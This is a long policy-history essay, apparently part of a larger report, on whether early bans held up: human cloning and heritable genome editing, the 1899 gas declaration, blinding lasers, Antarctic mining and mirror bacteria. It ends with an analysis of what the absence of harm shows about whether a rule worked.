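It is less clear whether the controls were early or late for human health than for the ozone layer. Since the 1980s, a slightly thinner ozone layer has let through some extra ultraviolet light, which has probably caused some skin cancers. These cancers may take decades to appear, and doctors can't tell them apart from the far larger number that ordinary sunlight causes.

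## Have bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing held?

Many governments banned reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing before anyone had used either to make a baby. Reproductive cloning would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. There is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. The ban on editing failed in 2018, when a scientist in China announced the birth of twins from embryos whose DNA he had altered.

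### How cloning works and how often it fails

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. No one had done this with a mammal before. Their method, nuclear transfer, works like this:

1. Remove the nucleus, which contains nearly all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg.
2. Place a body cell from the animal to be copied next to the empty egg.
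3. Apply an electric pulse, which fuses the two and starts the egg dividing.
4. Transfer the resulting embryo to the womb of a surrogate mother.

The egg has to reset the adult DNA so that the DNA can direct the growth of a whole animal, and this usually goes wrong. The Roslin team fused 277 eggs, obtained 29 embryos worth transferring, put them into 13 ewes and got one lamb. At the same success rate, producing one child would take 13 surrogates and about 23 egg donors, if each donor gave a dozen eggs. Many cloned animals also die late in pregnancy or soon after birth. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academies concluded that human reproductive cloning was dangerous and likely to fail, and recommended a legal ban.

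Cloning monkeys took another two decades. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported that it had transferred 79 embryos cloned from fetal cells to 21 surrogates, and two healthy monkeys were born. The team also transferred 181 embryos cloned from adult cells to 42 surrogates, but the two monkeys born from those embryos soon died.

### The laws after Dolly

Politicians reacted quickly to Dolly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within two weeks of the announcement. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It came into force in March 2001, but only for the states that had ratified it.

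Britain did not join, because its government thought an existing law was enough. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or use embryos without a licence. It also specifically banned replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, which was how its drafters had imagined cloning, but Dolly's makers had replaced the nucleus of an egg. The act also defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which nuclear transfer doesn't involve. The Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, argued in court that the act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge agreed, which left human cloning unregulated in Britain.

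Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act in under three weeks. The new act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any method other than fertilisation. Higher courts later decided that the 1990 act had covered cloned embryos after all. The episode illustrates a problem with writing rules early, since the drafters in 1990 had foreseen the danger but described it in terms of the wrong technique.

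Nearly every government at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on a treaty. France and Germany proposed banning only reproductive cloning. The United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries permitted. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", adopted by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

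The same dispute prevented a federal ban in the United States. In 2001 and 2003, the House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning, but the Senate passed neither bill. Supporters of research wanted a narrower ban, which opponents would not accept. More than a dozen states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintains that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission.

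### Has anyone tried?

Several people have claimed to have cloned a human or tried to. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humans, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. It never presented the girl or a DNA test. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist based in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women, without a lasting pregnancy. Nobody has independently confirmed his claim.

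Scientists can already make cloned human embryos. In 2013 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon used nuclear transfer to make embryos that developed far enough to yield stem cells. No one has shown whether such an embryo could become a healthy baby, and there is no ethical way to find out.

### What can go wrong with editing

Heritable editing became practical after 2012, when scientists introduced CRISPR, a tool in which a short piece of genetic material guides an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often disables the gene, but it can also copy in a corrected sequence.

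The CRISPR enzyme sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place. *Human germline gene editing needs global regulation* (2020) warns that these off-target cuts could cause cancer or genetic disease, and that CRISPR often edits only a small share of cells. An embryo in which only some cells carry the edit is called a mosaic. The child might still get the disease the edit was meant to prevent, and this is hard to predict. In a hypothetical embryo with 80 edited cells out of 100, a clinic that tested five cells at random would have about a one in three chance of finding only edited cells.

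Base editing, a newer technique, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. It is probably safer than tools that cut both, but it is not yet safe. According to a news page of the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, *Chemical & Engineering News* reported in June 2026 that base editing fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others.

An editing mistake in an embryo can affect every part of the resulting person's body and pass to their children, unlike a mistake in treating a patient's blood or liver.

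### Rules written before CRISPR

The main treaty on heritable editing is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on human rights in medicine, which opened for signature in April 1997, 15 years before CRISPR. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the "aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The convention binds the roughly 30 European states that have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, though both prohibit heritable editing under their own laws.

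Other countries had also acted early. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey of 14 countries that permitted embryonic stem cell research. The survey was completed before anyone had reported editing a human embryo, and 13 of the countries already prohibited heritable changes. The exception, the United States, relied on the FDA's control of clinical trials and on limits to federal funding.

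The American rules became much stricter in December 2015, through a paragraph in the annual budget. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people has to apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the FDA objects. The budget paragraph forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging an application for research in which scientists create or alter a human embryo to carry a heritable change. Under the version Congress passed for 2026, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30 days never start.

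The need for FDA permission is an unusually strong point of control because it applies even to trials that a private company pays for, whereas the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound scientists who took federal money. The paragraph does not stop privately funded laboratory research on embryos that nobody intends to transfer to a womb.

The prohibition is part of the annual budget, so it will lapse if Congress passes a budget without it. Congress has renewed it every year, and in June 2026 the House passed a budget for 2027 that repeats it. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the House text may be a step towards tighter restrictions, but it would only keep in place what has been law since 2015. The government is now running on an extension of current spending that ends on 11 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump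 signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. A July draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) continued the 2026 budget's conditions along with its money, so the prohibition presumably still applies.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) is the best count of national rules. It found relevant laws, regulations, guidelines or treaties in 96 of the 106 countries surveyed.

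| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing embryos to make a baby | Editing embryos only for laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or not mentioned | 21 | 62 |

Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that favours strict limits. In the group's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, its director, Marcy Darnovsky, said that a global agreement "could be within reach". That may be too hopeful. *Response to Levrier re* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021) later explained that the survey had classified the wording of each policy without examining its national context, so a guideline with no penalties could count as a prohibition in the same way as a criminal law. The survey placed China among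 the 70 countries in the first row two months before China made heritable editing a crime.

### He Jiankui and the Chinese rules

Scientists also set restraints of their own. In December 2015, an international summit chaired by David Baltimore and co-organised by the Chinese Academy of Sciences opposed using heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. A news report reprinted in *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) said that scientists had kept to the restraints proposed at Asilomar, and predicted that scientists in most or all countries would very likely accept the new ones too.

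The prediction proved wrong three years later. In November 2018, just before the second summit, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls known as Lulu and Nana. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the girls would be resistant to the virus. Their father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent infection at conception by washing the sperm. In one twin, the edit had changed only one of the two copies of the gene, which would give her little protection. A third edited child was born the next year.

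China already prohibited this. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, identify the main rule as a set of ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cells from 2003, which also prohibited human cloning. They did not stop him for several reasons:

- **They carried no real penalties.** Officials usually punished violations of such rules with criticism or a warning.
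- **Ethics review was local and weak.** Each institution ran its own committee. Members often held other jobs there and had no relevant training, and there was no clear government supervision. Investigators in Guangdong province later found that He had used a forged approval.
- **No agency was in charge.** Three national bodies had overlapping responsibilities for genome editing, and each could assume that another was handling the problem.

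Control over research money did not stop He Jiankui either. The investigators found that he had raised his own. Critics of the NIH guidelines in the 1970s had worried that privately funded research would escape those rules in the same way.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Since breaking the 2003 guidelines was not a crime, the court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence. A year later China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of three years in serious cases and seven in especially serious ones. China also amended its civil code to set conditions for medical research on human genes and embryos.

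### A failed early rule or an ordinary late one?

China's 2003 guidelines were in force 15 years before the births. If the harm is the birth of a child with an edited genome, which they were supposed to prevent, they were an early rule that failed. The criminal provision came two years after the births, so it was an ordinary late rule. He Jiankui's announcement worked as a focusing event, and according to Zou and colleagues it also moved other rules on genome editing from minor regulations into law.

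The guidelines seem to have failed even if the three children turn out to be healthy, because their families took the risk that the guidelines existed to prevent. If the harm is instead defined as injury to a child, the births were a near miss, and even the criminal provision may have come before any harm. No published medical examination shows whether the edits have hurt any of the children.

The guidelines may still have restrained other scientists. When Huang Junjiu of Sun Yat-sen University led the first reported editing of human embryos in 2015, his team used embryos that could not have developed into babies and was not trying to start a pregnancy. A rule without penalties can work fairly well on scientists who care what their colleagues and funders think. But one person can produce an edited baby, so a rule that most scientists obey is not enough.

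Professional opinion then split. The committee that ran the 2018 summit condemned any immediate trial but said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards future ones. In 2019, prominent scientists, including two of CRISPR's pioneers, called for a moratorium. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". The World Health Organization published a framework for governing genome editing the same year and planned to review it after three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

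### Companies that want to edit embryos

Secrecy was a large part of what He Jiankui did wrong, but since 2025 companies have announced similar plans openly. NPR (2025) reported on the first, Cathy Tie's Manhattan Project (later Manhattan Genomics), in August of that year. It closed in March 2026. Tie blamed "co-founder conflict" in a post quoted by Undark (2026), though her next company, Origin Genomics, called the closure a "constructive conclusion". Origin says it will work only in the United States, on severe inherited diseases, under independent ethics review. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York.

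Tie hopes to get around the federal prohibition using state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients take unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. This looks difficult because such laws generally apply only to treatments that have completed a first clinical trial, and the budget paragraph prevents that trial from starting.

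Going abroad may be easier. Another American company, Preventive, is looking at places with more flexible rules, including the United Arab Emirates, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is still doing preclinical research.

Many scientists and companies in the wider field want them to stop. In May 2025, ISCT and two other gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Bruce Levine, a former president of ISCT, said in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that scientists lack the tools to make it safe "now and for at least the next 10 ...". The organisations asked governments to strengthen their bans. They also proposed denying funding and academic rewards to researchers who go ahead, and restricting their access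 to equipment and materials.

The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). The three organisations repeated it in November 2025, in response to the companies' plans. In August 2026, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) again argued that there is little medical need for the technique and that its safety is unproven. Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include companies that sell gene therapies for existing patients. These companies would give up almost nothing under a moratorium, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. Those interests help explain why an industry group is asking for a ban, though they don't make the safety argument wrong.

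National rules are moving in different directions. Japan relied on guidelines until 17 July 2026, when its parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). South Africa's health department issued guidelines in 2024 that were more encouraging of heritable editing than other countries' rules, and a national dialogue there has since discussed when it might be acceptable. China's guidelines of July 2024 call any clinical use irresponsible for now, but describe the conditions under which the government might consider it.

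### Why has nobody cloned a person?

No human clone has been confirmed in the almost 30 years since Dolly, but the bans may not be the reason, because they had large gaps. The United States still has no federal statute against human cloning, and the UN declaration is not binding. Zavos and Clonaid both claimed to have gone ahead despite the general condemnation.

A better explanation is probably that human cloning was too dangerous and few people wanted it. Companies openly sell cloned dogs, cats and horses, but their customers accept a series of failed pregnancies in surrogate animals, which very few doctors or parents would accept in women. Most people who want a child also have safer ways to have one.

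When people want a fertility technique that their own country prohibits, clinics abroad can offer it. This has happened with "three-person IVF", in which doctors combine the parents' DNA with part of an egg from a second woman, usually to avoid a disease inherited through the mother. The United States prohibits it, but an investigation by the health news site STAT, described by Emma McDonald Kennedy (2026) for the Center for Genetics and Society, found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. If there had been comparable demand for cloning, it would probably have moved abroad too.

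The danger of human cloning and the lack of demand for it seem to explain most of the early restraint, but the bans may be part of the reason cloning has remained so unsafe. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, the British pioneers of in vitro fertilisation, went through about a hundred unsuccessful embryo transfers before the first birth in 1978, and doctors made the technique routine through years of legal practice. No respectable clinic has been able to learn by trial and error with human cloning.

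Bans on heritable editing will probably come under more pressure than bans on cloning. Editing needs far fewer eggs, and it offers parents a child of their own without a disease that runs in the family, which is more attractive than a copy. If Preventive or another company finds a willing government, the bans in 75 countries will not prevent the first birth.

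## Which other rules came before the harm they addressed?

In 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed to ban shells filled with poison gas, which no army had yet used in war. In 1915 the German army attacked with gas anyway. Three later rules have held up better so far: a treaty against blinding laser weapons, a ban on mining in Antarctica, and the first restrictions on mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

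### Poison gas

The governments that signed the declaration of 29 July 1899 promised not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". France, Germany and Russia ratified it, and it came into force the next year. Britain did not join until 1907.

The United States never signed. Its naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had yet built a practical gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would be crueller than other weapons or whether it might decide a war. This is essentially the dilemma that Collingridge described eighty years later. Mahan also saw no logic in protecting soldiers from gas while navies could still sink a ship at midnight and drown hundreds of sailors.

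The declaration's wording left two gaps. In October 1914, German guns fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that combined a chemical irritant with ordinary shrapnel, so spreading the irritant was not their "sole object". On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. Because cylinders are not projectiles, Germany could argue that it had kept to the declaration, but the attack was much harder to reconcile with a separate Hague rule against "poison or poisoned weapons".

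Better drafting would probably not have saved the ban. It had no inspectors, court or penalties, so the main deterrent was fear of retaliation. A general who expected gas to break the enemy line quickly could discount that risk. Britain retaliated with its own gas cylinders five months after Ypres. By 1916 both sides were firing shells filled mainly with poison, which broke the declaration on almost any reading. The declaration also stopped applying if a country outside it joined the war, as the United States did in 1917. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million.

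The declaration took effect 15 years before the harm its makers had named, so it was an early rule by any definition. It shows that an early rule may do very little once the people it binds have a strong reason to break it.

### Blinding laser weapons

A laser small enough for a soldier to carry can burn the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from over a kilometre away. By the 1980s armies routinely used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and accidents had shown that lasers could blind people. Britain sent lasers to the Falklands War in 1982 to dazzle Argentine pilots, though its defence secretary wrote the next year that nobody had used them in action.

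Sweden and Switzerland called for a ban on blinding weapons in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held a series of meetings of lawyers, soldiers and eye specialists, and Doswald-Beck, one of its lawyers, edited a book called *Blinding Weapons*. The campaigners argued that most wounded soldiers recover at least partly, but a soldier with burnt retinas stays blind for life.

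They had little time left, because in 1995 a Chinese state company was marketing a portable laser at arms fairs as a weapon that could injure eyes two or three kilometres away, and the US Army was preparing to produce one that fitted on a rifle. The Pentagon had long resisted a ban, but it changed its policy in September, after Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes, and cancelled the rifle laser in October. States adopted the protocol that month.

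The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. This wording closes the gap that "sole object" had left in the gas declaration. But the protocol still leaves a good deal legal:

- lasers that dazzle people temporarily
- rangefinders and guidance lasers, even if they blind someone by accident
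- lasers that attack cameras and other sensors
- weapons that can blind only people who are looking through binoculars or gunsights, because the ban protects the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses
- building and storing the prohibited weapons, since the ban covers only using them and transferring them to others.

Hungary became the 20th state to ratify the protocol on 30 January 1998, which meant the protocol would enter into force six months later, according to the ICRC's *Ban on Blinding Laser Weapons to Become Binding International Law* (1998). More than 100 states have now joined. There is no confirmed case of an army using a weapon designed to blind people, though other lasers have led to disputes. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two of its airmen, which China denied.

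The gas declaration also banned a weapon before any army had used it in battle, though supporters of the laser protocol often call it the first such ban since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets. The laser ban has lasted longer than the gas ban did, although neither had inspectors, but it has also been easier to keep. An army that wants to stop a pilot or gunner from seeing can legally dazzle them, and no government seems to have thought that blinding lasers could win it a war.

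### Mining in Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and most others do not recognise the claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set that dispute aside but did not mention mining. After oil prices soared in the 1970s, the treaty's members worried that someone would start drilling before there were any rules. In 1977 they urged everyone to hold off while they negotiated.

The result was the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988), which would have allowed mining under strict conditions. A company could have looked for minerals without international permission, but to go further it would have needed a new commission to agree unanimously to open the area and a smaller committee to approve the project. The convention would itself have been an early rule, since Antarctica had no mines.

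The convention never came into force. It needed the agreement of all seven countries with territorial claims, and in 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, and his French counterpart, Michel Rocard, refused to ratify it. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016) describes their refusal as a shock to the other members. According to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, 19 states signed the convention and none ratified it.

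Two shipping accidents had helped the opponents of mining. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American research station in Antarctica and leaked hundreds of thousands of litres of diesel. The *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska followed in March. Neither accident involved mining, but both made it easy to imagine an oil spill from Antarctic drilling.

Rejecting the convention risked leaving Antarctica with no mining rules at all. Rothwell (1990), writing in *The Antarctic Treaty System* while the outcome was still open, listed the treaty system's "disintegration" among the possibilities. Instead, within about two years, the members negotiated a stricter agreement, the Madrid Protocol. They signed it on 4 October 1991, and it came into force in 1998. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

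The ban on Antarctic mining is indefinite, as Tracey explains in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until then, the countries with a vote under the treaty can change the ban only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a conference to review it, but lifting the ban would require a binding set of mining rules and the consent of all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. The United States thought this too rigid and won an exit clause in return for its support. If a conference agrees to lift the ban and the change has not come into force within three years, a country can give notice and leave the protocol.

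Nobody has opened a mine in Antarctica. The mining ban's main weak point is its exception for science, because a seismic survey of the seabed looks much the same whether its purpose is research or finding oil. Critics consider some of Russia's surveys prospecting, though Russia calls them research. The ban has probably prevented little, since drilling through moving ice in such a remote place would cost far more than drilling almost anywhere else.

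### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce such an organism, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, so someone would have to build it.

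Until recently, some biologists wanted to make mirror bacteria. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 meeting in Virginia where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists gathered to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. That year the foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

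In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a long technical report. They argued that nobody should create these bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should not pay for such work. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had themselves spent years working towards creating mirror bacteria. An earlier warning had appeared in *Science* in 1992, but nobody followed it up with a thorough study of the risks.

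Immune cells recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit the receptor that should detect it. The body must also cut up a microbe's proteins to produce some of its strongest immune defences, but human enzymes cut mirror proteins poorly. Most antibiotics depend on shape too, as do the viruses that kill bacteria in soil and water. The signatories feared that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop them. WHO thinks scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines for people but probably could not protect every vulnerable species.

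#### Is the alarm overstated?

Critics doubt several steps in this argument, including whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects them to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" (Scientific American, *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

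Biologists can test this safely because an ordinary bacterium should grow on mirror nutrients just as a mirror bacterium would on ordinary ones. An unsigned set of slides on the National Academies' website reports such a test with a soil bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, which grew far worse on mirror nutrients. The slides acknowledge that this species is an extreme example. Some other bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as carbon dioxide. Slow growth might also matter less to an organism with few predators, though the slides note that some single-celled predators filter whatever is in the water, regardless of its shape.

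The evidence on immunity is also mixed. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, notes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and expects mirror bacteria to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. The slides argue that a mirror bacterium's toxins and other weapons would not work on human cells. The technical report reasonably responds that even normally harmless bacteria can kill people whose immune systems do not stop them from multiplying.

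The critics have shown that a catastrophe is less certain than some headlines suggest. But their case against banning the creation of a mirror organism is weaker, because there is little reason to make one. Mirror molecules could be valuable as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can already make many of them without a living mirror cell.

#### From warnings to a funding ban

Opposition to creating mirror life spread quickly through 2025. Participants at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar that February signed a statement against it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Several American funders ruled out paying for it, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards government action. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's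 Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to set "red lines".

Scientists disagree about where those lines should be. Many focus on the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. It would help make drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium much closer. Sebastian Oehm, co-founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not be "just before the final bad outcome", because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if nobody put them into a cell.

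The first binding rule on creating mirror organisms came in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more harmful, and a footnote lists creating mirror organisms as such research. Scientists and institutions that break the rule can lose their grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed instructions.

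As with the recombinant DNA guidelines, the government relies on its control of research money. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and states that stopping privately funded work would take a new law. It does not bind other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits making any microbe as a weapon, which would include mirror microbes, but it permits peaceful research.

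There should be time to do more. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still think scientists might need 10 to 30 years to create mirror life. The technical report estimated that creating it within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The report also judged that nobody is now trying, so the American ban has probably not yet stopped anyone.

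Most of the rules on reactors, laboratories and chemicals applied to scientists and companies that answered to a government. The bans on gas and lasers apply to armies that may be at war with each other, and the Madrid Protocol covers territory that no single government controls. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, so no company has a product to defend and campaigners cannot point to victims.

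## Which celebrated cases really came first, and did the rules prevent anything?

Ten of the twelve rules in the table below were in force before the harm their makers had named. Three of those ten dealt with a demonstrated hazard.

| Rule | Warning | Rule adopted | First constraint | First harm of the kind named | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration | By 1899 | July 1899, in force 1900 | No clear case | April 1915 | Before any harm |
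| Apollo quarantine | 1962 | 1967, with a regulation in July 1969 | July 1969 | None | Before any harm |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | September 1973 | June 1976 | June 1976, after a voluntary pause from July 1974 | None known | Before any harm |
| American aerosol ban | June 1974 | 1978 | 1978 | About 1979 | Before any harm |
| European protocol on human cloning | By 1990 | January 1998, in force 2001 | No clear case | None confirmed | Before any harm |
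| China's guidelines on edited embryos | By 1997 | 2003 | Perhaps 2015 | 2018 | Before any harm |
| American funding ban on mirror organisms | December 2024 | July 2026 | None yet | None | Before any harm |
| American reactor licensing | 1947, in public by 1954 | August 1954 | 1955 | October 1957, in Britain | After a demonstrated hazard |
| Blinding laser protocol | 1986 | October 1995, in force 1998 | October 1995 | None confirmed | After a demonstrated hazard |
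| Antarctic mining ban | By 1977 | October 1991, in force 1998 | No clear case | None | After a demonstrated hazard |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 | September 1987, in force January 1989 | July 1989 | About 1979 | After the damage |
| China's criminal law on edited embryos | By 1997 | 2020 | Not known | 2018 | After the damage |

Several of these placements are debatable. Reactor licensing seems to have come late if the deaths at Los Alamos count as the harm, but the people who created it feared a large radioactive release near a city.

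Laboratory infections were a demonstrated hazard before recombinant DNA, but nobody had seen added genes make a harmless bacterium dangerous. The timing of the biologists' public warning was partly chance. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, write that Pollack and Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers but never sent it.

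The aerosol ban preceded the harm by only about a year, and only if Benedick is right about when Antarctic ozone losses accelerated. The Montreal Protocol would rank higher in the table if only injury to people counted as harm. So would China's criminal law, because nobody has shown that gene editing injured the three children. Poison was an old hazard in war by 1899, but no army had yet fired a gas shell. Lasers had blinded people by accident before anyone banned them as weapons. The spills that helped end plans for Antarctic mining came from ships, so they showed the danger of spilt oil but not of mining.

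Most of these twelve rules were included because people say they came early, so the fact that ten did doesn't show how often foresight succeeds. It is more useful to know that the harm still followed three of the ten: the gas declaration, the aerosol ban and China's guidelines. The other seven have no such harm on record, at least where they applied.

### What a quiet record shows

If no disaster follows a safety rule, the rule may have worked, there may have been no danger, or everyone may have been lucky. Waiting longer does little to show which is true if a disaster was unlikely even without the rule.

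Suppose experts think there is a 2% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, it will certainly cause a disaster within 20 years unless a rule prevents it. The government makes a rule, and the experts think it equally likely to work perfectly or to do nothing. Now imagine 1,000 technologies in this position:

1. 980 of them are harmless, so they have a quiet record whatever the rule does.
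2. 20 are dangerous. The rule prevents a disaster in 10 cases and fails in the other 10.
3. After 20 years, 990 technologies have a quiet record. The rule prevented a disaster in 10 of those, or about 1%.

The chance that the rule would prevent a disaster was also 1% at the start, so twenty years without a disaster should raise the experts' confidence that the rule works only from 50% to 50.5%.

The result would be different if they had put the chance of danger at 90%. Then 900 of the technologies would be dangerous, the rule would prevent disaster in 450 of them, and 550 would have a quiet record. The rule would account for 450 of those 550 quiet records, or 82%, and confidence in it should rise to 91%.

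Suppose a technology would cause a disaster with probability p if nothing restrained it. Avoiding disaster is then 1/(1 − p) times as likely under a rule that works as under a useless one. That ratio is 1.02 when p is 2% and 10 when p is 90%. George Mueller put the chance of deadly lunar material at one in a hundred million. If he was right, everyone's survival is almost no evidence that the quarantine worked.

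It is harder to tell whether rules prevented reactor accidents, because nobody knows how often accidents would have happened without them. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* cites the Rasmussen report, a 1975 study of American reactor safety. The report put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per year of reactor operation, without allowing for human error. At the higher rate, the chance of 1,000 reactor-years passing without such an accident would be only about 2%, so a clean record that long would be strong evidence that something had made reactors safer. At the lower rate, the chance would be 96%, so the same record would be unremarkable.

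### Evidence that can separate the two

Other evidence has to do most of the work, and there are roughly four places to look for it.

Scientists can model what would have happened without a rule. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) does this for the ozone controls and is by far the best model of this kind. For reactors there is only a partial model, Brookhaven's 1957 study, which estimated the consequences of an accident but not its likelihood.

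Researchers can also look at places without the rule. This works best for cloning, since nobody has confirmed a human clone even where no law forbade it. The fire at Windscale, which had no outside regulator, is a point in favour of licensing reactors, but it is only one accident, at a reactor quite unlike an American power station. Ozone allows no such comparison. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) counts 197 states in the Montreal Protocol and no withdrawals, and in any case all states share one atmosphere.

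An audit of the barriers can show whether a precaution would have worked, even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Degroot's archival study did this for the Apollo quarantine and found that it leaked badly. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that Degroot sees the episode as an example of a wider tendency in scientific projects to play down unlikely catastrophes and concentrate on smaller, likelier problems. If he is right, people will most neglect the barriers against unlikely catastrophes, where the absence of a disaster reveals least about whether the barriers work. Chinese investigators also carried out a kind of audit when they found that He Jiankui's ethics approval was forged, but only after the gene-edited babies were born.

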